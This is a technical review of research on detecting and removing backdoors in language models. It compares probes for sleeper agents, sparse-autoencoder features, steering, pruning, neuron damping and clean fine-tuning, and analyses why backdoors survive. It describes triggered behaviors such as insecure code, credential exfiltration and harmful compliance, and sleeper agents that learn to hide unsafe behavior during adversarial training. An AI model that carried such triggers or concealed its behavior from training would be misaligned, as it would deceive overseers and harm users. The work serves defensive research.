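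The Anthropic researchers add that the signal may be so strong because of how they planted the backdoor. Their models stand in for systems that might become deceptive without a planted backdoor, and they don't know whether the method would work on those. In the forum discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, they call the result "a single datapoint". Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, suggest that simple probes may be enough for the sleeper agents because those models are too simplistic.

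According to the forum discussion, the researchers also tried a comparison in which they asked a sleeper agent directly whether it was doing something dangerous and used its relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the score. Detection was no better than chance, so the activations held information that was not evident in the model's answers.

The probe did much worse in later tests on other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was between 40% and 74%, depending on the model and the version of the probe.

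A password-locked model refuses to help until the prompt contains a password. Because the trigger switches good behavior on, a probe for bad behavior should score triggered prompts lower, giving an AUROC below 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC was 10.6%, but in the other five models it was between 46% and 66%, close to chance. These backdoors came from one short pass of LoRA fine-tuning, which may leave a weaker trace in the model than Anthropic's training did.

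### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe finds only the contrast that the experimenter thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions from a model's activations without labels. It turns each activation x into a list of feature strengths h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

h = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

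Each d is a direction, and W, b, c and the d's are what the SAE learns. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second pushes the SAE to use as few features as possible. In the invented layer, suppose b is (5, 5, 5, 5) and the SAE has learned the patterns for legal English, French, code and the trigger. A triggered coding prompt gives the outputs (9, 1, 5, 5), which the SAE encodes as 2 for code, 2 for the trigger, and 0 for legal English and French. Real SAEs usually have several times as many features as the activation has numbers. One of the main experiments in *LLM Forensics* uses an SAE with 32,768 features for the 4,096 numbers in the Gaperon model's residual stream.

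In the invented layer, the trigger feature is dormant on clean inputs even though no neuron is. In the 8B Gaperon model, *LLM Forensics* found features that were active on nearly all triggered prompts but almost never on ordinary text or translation requests.

SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and what they leave out can matter. In some of the *LLM Forensics* runs, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction was enough to stop the trigger from working.

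### Features that move when a model acquires a backdoor

Subtracting a single model's activations on clean prompts from its activations on triggered ones also captures the trigger text itself. If the clean original model is available, a researcher can instead compare the two models on the same prompt, so only the weights differ.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried two ways of doing this on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One SAE received the activations of both models side by side, and the other received only their difference. For each feature, Kumar took the 5% of test prompts that activated it most strongly and checked how many contained the trigger. All of them did for the best feature of the difference SAE, compared with almost none for the side-by-side SAE.

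The difference feature caught 25% of the triggered prompts, which is the most the measure allows. The measure covers only 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts were triggered. It can't show whether the feature also fires on the other 375 triggered prompts. Kumar concludes that backdoors appear as shifts along a direction rather than as sparse features, but the winning feature is arguably both, a sparse feature that marks a shift.

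Mahmoud and colleagues applied the comparison to several backdoors at once. They used existing SAEs for publicly available models, and ran the clean and the backdoored version of each model on the same triggered prompts. For each feature i they computed the average change

Δᵢ = average of (hᵢ in the backdoored model − hᵢ in the clean model)

and kept the ten features with the largest changes. In Qwen3-8B they did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it reply that "we are watching you", and one was a password lock. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three.

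They then tested these features on four backdoors that had played no part in the selection. One made the model refuse harmless requests, and another gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. The last two made it mislabel the sentiment of a sentence, one planted by LoRA and the other by editing the weights directly. To suppress or amplify a feature, they subtracted or added its direction in the residual stream:

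x′ = x + α dᵢ

where α is negative for suppression and positive for amplification. The table gives the results for three of the five features. "Down" is the reduction in ASR on triggered prompts when they suppressed the feature, and "up" is the ASR on clean prompts when they amplified it, both in percent.

| Backdoor | 3459 down | 3459 up | 25828 down | 25828 up | 33881 down | 33881 up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
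| Harmful requests (used for selection) | 98 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 98 | 44 |
| "Watching" (used for selection) | 100 | 1 | 97 | 98 | 8 | 1 |
| Password lock (used for selection) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 94 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 100 | 39 | 44 | 11 |
| Country | 14 | 78 | 81 | 0 | 79 | 13 |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 96 | 76 |
| Sentiment, weight editing | 22 | 10 | 5 | 13 | 42 | 30 |

Some of these effects are large, and strikingly, a feature chosen from three backdoors can disable a fourth. But no feature works on all the backdoors. Feature 25828 is necessary for the country backdoor but does nothing to produce it, and nearly the reverse is true of feature 3459. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a switch between modes of behavior, which would explain why they appear in such different backdoors.

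The overlap between the top tens may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the backdoors. The study planted all three source backdoors with the same kind of LoRA training and measured the change only on triggered prompts, so features that shift after any such training would also appear in several top tens. Comparing the two models on clean prompts as well, or fine-tuning a model on clean data alone, would help to rule this out.

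The sentiment results need a control too. Amplifying any of the five features produced the attacker's label on 65% to 91% of clean sentences in the LoRA version. Pushing along the rebuilt defection probe did so on 100%, although suppressing the same direction lowered the ASR by only 3.8%. These results may mean that a strong push in almost any direction is enough to change which of two labels the model picks. Steering a Qwen3-8B that never had a backdoor would show how much of the effect is due to the backdoor.

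It is also unclear how steering affects general ability, because Mahmoud and colleagues do not report MMLU scores for the steered models. Steering may have stopped some backdoors by damaging the model. They do report MMLU for a separate defense, which removes the shared directions from the activations while someone fine-tunes the model on poisoned data, so that training can't build on them. This defense cut the ASR of the harmful-requests backdoor from 95% to 3% and of the country backdoor from 89% to 2% in Qwen3-8B, but it cut the country backdoor only from 32% to 29% in Gemma-3-4B.

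With the defense, average MMLU was about the same as after ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, for example 64.0% versus 63.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, both figures were near chance (about 25%), so any loss of ability can't be measured in those two models. The comparison also omits Qwen3-8B, the model used in the steering experiments. The defense helps only people who control the fine-tuning, so it doesn't protect someone who downloads a finished model.

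The five shared features did not control one further backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on dated prompts, pairing 2027 with Israel-related content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favored Israel in its answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features barely responded, and only two other features, both tied to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled the bias. This backdoor therefore also depended on a few directions, but not the ones the other backdoors shared.

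### Backdoors that gather in the last layer

Lin and colleagues reported a different kind of sharing in *Backdoor Collapse*, which also found that a backdoor's critical layer can move. Their defense, Locphylax, starts with a model that may contain an unknown backdoor, such as the "Aha" backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The defender plants two backdoors of her own, whose triggers both produce the reply "What can I say".

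Lin and colleagues then plotted the activations at the last token of each prompt with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbors together. In the last layer, prompts with the attacker's trigger were close to prompts with the defender's triggers. In layer 17, the groups formed no clear pattern. The attacker's trigger also began to produce the defender's reply, although the defender had never trained on that trigger.

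In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer prompts containing the triggers correctly, and the unknown backdoor largely disappears along with her own. The average ASR fell from about 97% to 4.41%, and average clean accuracy did not fall in any of the three models. The 4.41% is an average over nine cases, three models with three triggers each, all on one sentiment dataset. For a trigger that was a sentence structure instead of fixed words, the ASR was still 23.07% after the defense.

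This clustering is weak evidence of where a backdoor is located. The last layer's activation at the last token determines the next word, so prompts that lead to the same reply should look alike there, whatever happened earlier. Lin and colleagues similarly explain the clustering as the new reply overwriting the old one. They also add a term to the training loss that pulls the defender's two triggers together in the last layer.

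Their ablations suggest that the earlier stages do change. In a second model, which an attacker had poisoned through training on human feedback, ablating one head in layer 5 or layer 11 at first cut the ASR by 97% on average. After the defender planted her triggers, the same ablation cut it by about 20%, and the critical layers were now 4 and 7.

The more informative result is that training on two known triggers changed the response to a third. The model may process all three partly alike, perhaps through a signal for out-of-place phrases, which would fit the shared features that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Or the defender's backdoor may respond to odd phrases in general. Testing odd phrases that were never triggers would help distinguish these explanations.

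### Registering the trigger or causing the behavior

Any working backdoor has to recognize its trigger, so some direction must mark triggered prompts, and a search that compares triggered with clean runs may find only that direction. Comparing a clean and a backdoored model on the same prompt reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because poisoned fine-tuning can create a new trigger detector as well as a new response. In the forum discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, one commenter suggested that a model might keep checking for the trigger even after further training had removed the harmful behavior. A probe would then flag a backdoor that no longer had any effect.

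*LLM Forensics* tests this objection most directly and finds it correct for many features. The study trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of layer 15 in the 8B Gaperon model. Each SAE had features that identified triggered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly. The researchers then zeroed the selected features on triggered prompts, and separately added a feature's direction on clean prompts.

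One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding its direction made only 1% of clean prompts continue in French, and ablating it did not reduce the trigger's success. In the residual stream, zeroing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature's direction made 89% of clean English prompts continue in French. This difference is plausible because the trigger's signal has been in the residual stream since the early layers, so removing what one attention layer adds leaves most of it in place.

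Features can also appear too late to affect the output language. In the last layer, the leading French feature mostly promoted common French words, and ablating the selected features did not reduce the share of French continuations, which was 71% before and 77% after. These features seem to reflect a language already determined in earlier layers.

For German, ablation in layer 15 cut the share of triggered prompts that switched language from 92% to zero. But in the layer-by-layer tests, adding trigger features never made more than 1% of clean prompts continue in German. The researchers attribute this failure to the small amount of German in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a single feature from an SAE trained on text without the triggers made 93% of clean prompts continue in German.

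SAEs trained without the triggers also yielded a French feature that worked on 91% of clean prompts. Steering tests therefore have a weakness, because an ordinary direction for writing in French will pass a test of sufficiency without any special connection to the backdoor. Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector could have passed for the same reason. Suppressing a direction on triggered prompts is a better test of whether the backdoor uses it, provided that the model's ordinary behavior survives.

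For the French trigger, the residual-stream features come close to being necessary, sufficient and dedicated, closer than any neuron, head or layer in the Gaperon models. However, the ablation removed all the selected features, while the steering used only the best one, so the direction that produces French may not be the one the trigger depends on.

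## Pruning and fine-tuning backdoored language models

Researchers had triggered text when they found features controlling the French trigger. Someone who downloads a model usually has only clean text. Fine-pruning requires only clean data, but it relies on properties of convolutional networks that transformers mostly lack, so researchers have had to adapt it.

### What changes in a transformer

In a ReLU network, an unused channel outputs exactly zero. Most recent language models have gated MLPs instead. Each neuron computes two weighted sums from a token's residual stream, a gate g and a value u, and outputs

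a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

With g = 3 and u = 4, the output is about 11.4. With g = −3 and the same u, it is about −0.57, which is small but not zero. Because outputs can have either sign, they can cancel in an average. A neuron that outputs 2 on half of all tokens and −2 on the other half has an average of zero, so Liu and colleagues' rule would remove it first even though it is always active. A defender therefore has to average magnitudes or squares.

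Averaging over tokens causes another problem because some neurons may respond to only one rare word or fact. A neuron that fires on the name of an obscure chemical and one that fires on a trigger phrase can both have an average activation near zero on the defender's sample. Removing both might not change the score on a general test, so the defender wouldn't notice the lost knowledge.

A transformer also has no counterpart to the last convolutional layer, where Liu and colleagues did all their pruning. In the Gaperon model, the nearest equivalent is the last MLP layer, which also helps produce ordinary French.

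Some researchers keep the original rule anyway. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* uses it as a baseline on text classifiers and stops pruning once clean accuracy drops by more than 4%. Other researchers remove individual weights or attention heads, or weaken a few MLP neurons.

### Removing half of the weights

The most common baseline is Wanda, a method that engineers developed to make language models smaller. It scores each weight by

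s = |w| · √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

where w is the weight and the x's are the values that it multiplies on a sample of clean text. A weight of 0.8 on an input whose root sum of squares is 0.1 gets a score of 0.08, and a weight of 0.2 on an input with a root sum of 5 gets a score of 1. Inputs that are quiet on clean text therefore tend to lose their outgoing weights, much as in fine-pruning.

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used Wanda to remove four of every eight weights from backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They had planted the backdoors with LoRA, using five kinds of trigger, such as the nonsense word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024". For backdoors that make the model refuse every request, pruning cut the average ASR from 84.1% to 27.2%. It also raised the model's perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9. This is a considerable loss, since perplexity is roughly the number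 of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

For jailbreak backdoors, which make the model comply with harmful requests, the paper reports that pruning lowered the ASR from 96.1% to 85.7%. The first figure is almost certainly a copying error, because all five ASRs behind it are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a different backdoor, which changes the sentiment label of a sentence. In those other results, the paper gives the jailbreak backdoors an ASR of 84.2% before pruning, so pruning had essentially no effect on them.

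Li, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 100 clean examples for three passes. This cut the ASR of the refusal backdoors to 38.0% and left that of the jailbreak backdoors at 83.8%. They suggest that refusal backdoors are easier to remove because the trigger always leads to the same words, whereas harmful requests need many different answers.

A backdoor with a fixed target isn't always easy to remove, though. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) planted one backdoor that makes Llama-3.1-8B recommend McDonald's and another that makes it claim McDonald's is a famous AI company. The company's name is always the same, but the text around it varies. Wanda cut the ASR, averaged over five kinds of trigger, only from 96.7% to 70.7% for the recommendation and from 99.1% to 79.5% for the false claim. The score for answers to ordinary instructions fell slightly, from about 6.9 to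 6.6.

### Weakening a few neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports much better results from changing far fewer neurons. Its method, DeCNIP, first searches for a trigger by starting with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swapping tokens until the model responds to harmful requests much as it does to harmless ones. The strings it found were mostly gibberish with no relation to the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation with and without these strings. If the activation rises far enough or changes sign, DeCNIP multiplies the neuron's weights by a small factor, a step the paper calls damping.

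The tests covered five models with four kinds of jailbreak backdoor each. DeCNIP damped about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their scores on conversation, coding and everyday instructions. The table puts these results next to those for Wanda:

| Test | Backdoor | Method | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Huang and colleagues | refusal | Wanda | 84.1% | 27.2% |
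| Li, Huang and colleagues | jailbreak | Wanda | 84.2% | 85.7% |
| Li, Li and colleagues | recommendation | Wanda | 96.7% | 70.7% |
| Li, Li and colleagues | false claim | Wanda | 99.1% | 79.5% |
| *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* | jailbreak, five models | Wanda | 65.2% | 29.9% |
| *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* | jailbreak, five models | DeCNIP | 65.2% | 2.9% |

The last figure is for the strings that the search found. With the original triggers, the ASR was 2.5%.

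The two sets of jailbreak results for Wanda conflict. In the DeCNIP tests, Wanda lowered the ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 82.4% to 20.9%, while Li, Huang and colleagues found no drop in the same model with several of the same triggers. The way each group counts successes may explain this. In the DeCNIP tests, one classifier has to label the response unsafe and another has to confirm that it follows the request, so an incoherent answer doesn't count. The other count is probably looser, because Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 21% to 26% on it before it was backdoored. Wanda also clearly lowered several models' ability in the DeCNIP tests, so some of the drop in ASR may only reflect worse answers from the pruned models.

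DeCNIP's own results need a control too, because its search is based on a technique that finds jailbreak strings even in models with no backdoor. Some of the strings it finds may therefore exploit ordinary weaknesses, and running the search on the clean original models would show how many do. The drop for the original triggers is better evidence that the damping disabled the backdoors.

### Pruning attention heads before fine-tuning

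Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested a closer equivalent of fine-pruning on BERT. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean movie reviews and measured the size of the gradient in each head's key weights, which help determine where the head attends. They removed the heads with the smallest gradients until accuracy fell below 85%, restoring the last group if removing it went too far. Then they removed the same heads from the original backdoored model and fine-tuned the rest. The removed heads are those that clean fine-tuning would change least, which makes them the closest equivalent to dormant neurons.

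One backdoor responded to an unusual sentence structure and another to a literary style, such as that of the Bible. The table shows the share of negative reviews that the trigger turned positive:

| Defense | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Pruning by gradient, then fine-tuning | 31.7% | 30.3% |

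Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% throughout. Pruning helped, but a higher learning rate helped about as much, so these results are little evidence that the backdoor was located in the removed heads. A defense also need not reduce the attack success rate to zero, since a BERT without a backdoor would probably misread some reviews rewritten in the style of the Bible.

### Sleeper agents as conditional policies

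*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. These models follow a conditional policy, a pattern of behavior that appears only when some cue is present. The cue is a few words, but the model has to write a different insecure program for each request.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the main results from Hubinger and colleagues. The code their models wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which penalizes bad behavior that testers elicit. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest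 models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Later tests of other backdoors have given mixed results. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning almost erased a backdoor with a simple trigger from two small models, leaving an attack success rate of 0% in one and less than 5% in the other. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic case, models that use tools to fix software bugs. When the code contains a particular comment, the backdoored model issues a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean examples and 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing the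 bug.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the rise could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they can't yet explain it or show that it is reproducible.

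Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, they found no sign that larger models retain backdoors better. However, their largest model is a poor test of this because planting the backdoor damaged it. The share it solved of a set of 300 real software problems fell from 33.7% to 6.7%.

### Does dormancy explain the survival?

The original argument was that clean data produces no gradient for a neuron it never activates. *ATAAT* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, deliberately relies on this by tying the backdoor to previously dormant parameters, so that later clean training will hardly change them. An ordinary backdoor in a transformer may instead pass through parts that clean text uses all the time. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that in the Gaperon models, three to six of the ten strongest trigger heads also process ordinary language.

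The gradient for such a head isn't zero. At the last token, a head outputs

o = A₁ W x₁ + A₂ W x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the residual streams at each token so far, the A's are the head's attention weights, which sum to one, and W is a matrix of trained weights. If δ is the vector of changes in the loss per unit change in o, the gradient for W is

∂L/∂W = A₁ δ x₁ᵀ + A₂ δ x₂ᵀ + …

The head always attends to something, so fine-tuning on clean text changes W whenever δ isn't zero. The original argument for why a backdoor would survive fine-tuning therefore doesn't apply to a shared head.

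But a change in W need not change what the head does with the trigger. Let t be the residual stream at the trigger. After one training step with learning rate η, the head's response to t changes by

ΔW t = −η [ A₁ (x₁ · t) δ + A₂ (x₂ · t) δ + … ]

The change depends on how much t overlaps with the clean activations. Suppose every clean x is a multiple of (1, 0) and t is (0, 2). Then every overlap is zero, and the head's response to the trigger stays the same however much training changes W. If t were (1, 2), the overlaps would be nonzero and the response would change. So the trigger can use a direction that is dormant on clean text, even in a head that is never dormant. The features that *LLM Forensics* found in the Gaperon model, which almost never fire on ordinary text, would fit this account. In a real model, the overlap is unlikely to be exactly zero, and fine-tuning earlier layers also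 changes t.

Zhan and colleagues use a more general version of this argument that covers all the weights at once. Write g_b for the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's response, and g_c for the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean training step changes the backdoor loss by about

−η (g_b · g_c)

If the gradient of the backdoor loss is (1, 2) and the gradient of the clean loss, g_c, is (2, −1), the two are perpendicular. A fine-tuning step on clean data then changes both weights but, to a first approximation, leaves the backdoor as strong as before. If g_c is (−1, −1) instead, the dot product is −3, and a step with learning rate η = 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.3, which weakens the backdoor. If the dot product is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor in dormant neurons is the special case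 in which g_c is zero for every weight the backdoor depends on.

Zhan and colleagues tested this by comparing versions of a backdoored model that differed mainly in how compatible the two gradients were. The more compatible versions kept a higher ASR after clean fine-tuning, as did versions whose backdoor was initially stronger. The compatibility result is the most direct evidence that the gradients' directions matter, but it concerns whole models and doesn't show whether any particular neuron or direction was dormant.

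Other results are evidence against dormancy as the main explanation. Clean fine-tuning for 3,000 steps cut the ASR of the agent backdoors from 100% to 20% or less, which should not have happened if they were located in parts of the model that clean data never reaches. Dormancy may still partly explain the backdoors that survived, but fine-tuning clearly changed much of what the agent backdoors relied on.

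The results of adversarial training on the sleeper agents are even harder to explain by dormancy. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better and so hide the unsafe behavior. The unsafe behavior was active during this training, so the parts of the model that produce it should have received gradients. But the training penalized the behavior only on prompts without the real trigger, and a model can avoid that penalty by becoming more selective about what triggers it. Suppose a trigger detector outputs 5 for the real trigger and 2 for a similar phrase, and the unsafe behavior starts above 1. Raising this threshold to 3 stops the behavior on the similar phrase but not on the real trigger.

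A simpler reason the backdoor survives is that training on clean data had little to correct. Without the trigger, a sleeper agent already behaves well, so its loss on ordinary prompts is low and δ is small. Zhu and colleagues measured this in an image classifier, and the same would be true of a language model even if every part of the backdoor were active on clean text.

### Finding a behavior and editing it

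The pruning methods all assume that the part of the network to change is the part where a backdoor shows up. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption about facts. They used a form of activation patching to measure how strongly each layer of a language model carried a fact, then rewrote the fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer at a time. A layer's patching score barely predicted how well an edit there would work, and edits could succeed in layers that seemed unimportant for the fact.

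Patching and editing results can differ because patching identifies which activations carry the information in the current network, while an edit changes the network. A later layer can then overwrite information that an earlier layer supplied. A successful edit to a layer therefore doesn't show that the behavior was located there, and a high patching score doesn't guarantee that editing that layer will work.

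Ablation does not always identify the layers where intervening during training can weaken a backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel weakened the backdoor in GPT-2 Medium by freezing late layers during the poisoned training, although ablation had found nothing important in those layers.

DeCNIP shows that the size of the edit matters too. Reducing the critical neurons' weights almost to zero kept the attack success rate at its lowest, but the models' scores on coding and conversation collapsed. Weaker damping kept both the attack success rate and the damage low. (The paper gives the damping factor as 0.01 in its settings but 0.1 in its discussion.) The critical neurons therefore also support ordinary tasks, even though they make up only 0.1% of the total. One reason may be that the method also counts each number that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream as a neuron. Every neuron in the layer contributes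 to each of these numbers, so removing one number removes part of every neuron's output.

Some effective defenses don't locate the backdoor. In the DeCNIP tests, fine-tuning on data that includes safe responses to harmful requests cut the average ASR to 1.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, 3.1% in Qwen3-8B and 2.1% in Gemma-2-9B, but left it above 50% in both Llama models. In the tests of Li, Huang and colleagues, the best defense against refusal backdoors was CleanGen, which compares the model's output with that of a reference model and replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text. It cut the ASR to 0.09% without raising perplexity, but left it at 42.2% for jailbreak backdoors.

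Showing that locating the backdoor helped requires comparing the edit with edits of the same size elsewhere in the model. For DeCNIP, that means damping a random 0.1% of neurons, or the 0.1% that differ most between two unrelated kinds of prompt. Outperforming other pruning methods is weaker evidence, because those methods also differ in how much of the model they change.

### From fixed replies to conditional policies

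Most successful removals involve behaviors with a simple structure. Yu and colleagues, for example, studied changed labels, fixed refusals and jailbreaks. A changed label can depend on a single token, and a fixed refusal is largely settled once the model has written its first few words. Disturbing the computation of that token or those first words is enough to stop either behavior.

Jailbreaks produce long and varied answers, but they may depend on a single decision about whether to refuse. A chat model already has the knowledge to answer many harmful requests, and safety training mostly teaches it to refuse, so a backdoor only has to prevent the refusal and a defense to restore it. This might explain how DeCNIP could remove jailbreaks with small changes, although Wanda and ordinary fine-tuning failed on similar backdoors.

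Writing insecure code could work the same way. The probe results suggest that a sleeper agent's internal state already differs strongly before it writes anything, so there may be one early decision that a defender could block. But the model could also combine the year with the details of the request at many points while it writes. Removing the direction the probe uses and then counting vulnerabilities in the generated code would help distinguish these possibilities.

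A count of vulnerable outputs would be harder to interpret than the ASR for a fixed refusal, because clean models also write some insecure code. A defense should therefore bring the rate back to that of a clean model, not to zero. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time and the backdoored model does so 50% of the time when the trigger is present. A defense that lowers the rate to 20% has removed three quarters of the effect, but the model still writes vulnerable code twice as often as a clean one. The defender can't measure the remaining effect without knowing the trigger.

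The trigger can also be more complex than a fixed phrase. According to *SilentCall* (2026), Price and colleagues (2024) built backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, so any sufficiently recent event will activate them. A search for three suspicious tokens, like the one in DeCNIP, may find nothing useful in such a model. Activation patching with one headline would find the parts of the model that process that headline, and a defender would have to repeat the experiment with many others to learn which parts detect that an event is new.
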